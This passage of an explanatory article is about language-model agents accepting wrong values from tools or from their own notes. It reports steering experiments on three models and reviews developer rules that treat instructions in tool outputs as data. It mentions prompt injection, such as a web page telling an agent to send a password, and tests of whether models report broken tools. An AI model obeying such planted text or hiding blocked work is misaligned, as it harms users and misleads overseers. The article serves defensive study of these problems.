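At low strength, the intervention helped Qwen3-30B. The model adopted wrong values less often (45%, down from 58%), answered correctly more often despite a wrong output (29%, up from 23%), and stayed at 100% accuracy when outputs were correct. At four times that strength, it adopted wrong values only 3% of the time, but its accuracy with correct outputs fell to 10%.

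The other two models gained less. As the researchers increased the steering strength, GPT-OSS-20B's adoption fell from 46% to 31%, but the share of runs without a usable answer rose from 23% to 41%. With Gemma, light steering lowered correct answers from 17% to 7%, and steering in the opposite direction raised them to as much as 36%. The difference in activity is evidently not a simple signal of doubt that developers can strengthen.

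### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should treat instructions it finds in documents, search results and tool returns as information, not as orders. It also says that Claude may reasonably trust an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites.

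The constitution also advises Claude to match its trust in an information channel to the channel's security, and never to assume that a channel is fully secure. It says channels that only Claude can write to are typically more secure than those that operators or users can write to. This is sound advice about tampering, but a secure memory store may still be full of Claude's own mistakes, so security alone doesn't determine how much a note is worth as evidence.

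The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec treat tool outputs as untrusted by default and give the instructions inside them no authority. This rule protects an agent from a web page containing an instruction to send somebody a password. It doesn't specify how much the agent should believe a page's factual claims, such as a wrong year for a mill's closure.

The published tests similarly focus on whether a model obeys the wrong party and whether it is honest with the user. Both companies report how well their models resist prompt injection, in which text from a tool contains orders for the agent. OpenAI also tests whether its models tell users about broken tools and blocked work. An agent could do well on all of these tests and still accept a wrong value in the right format, or count its own note as a second source.
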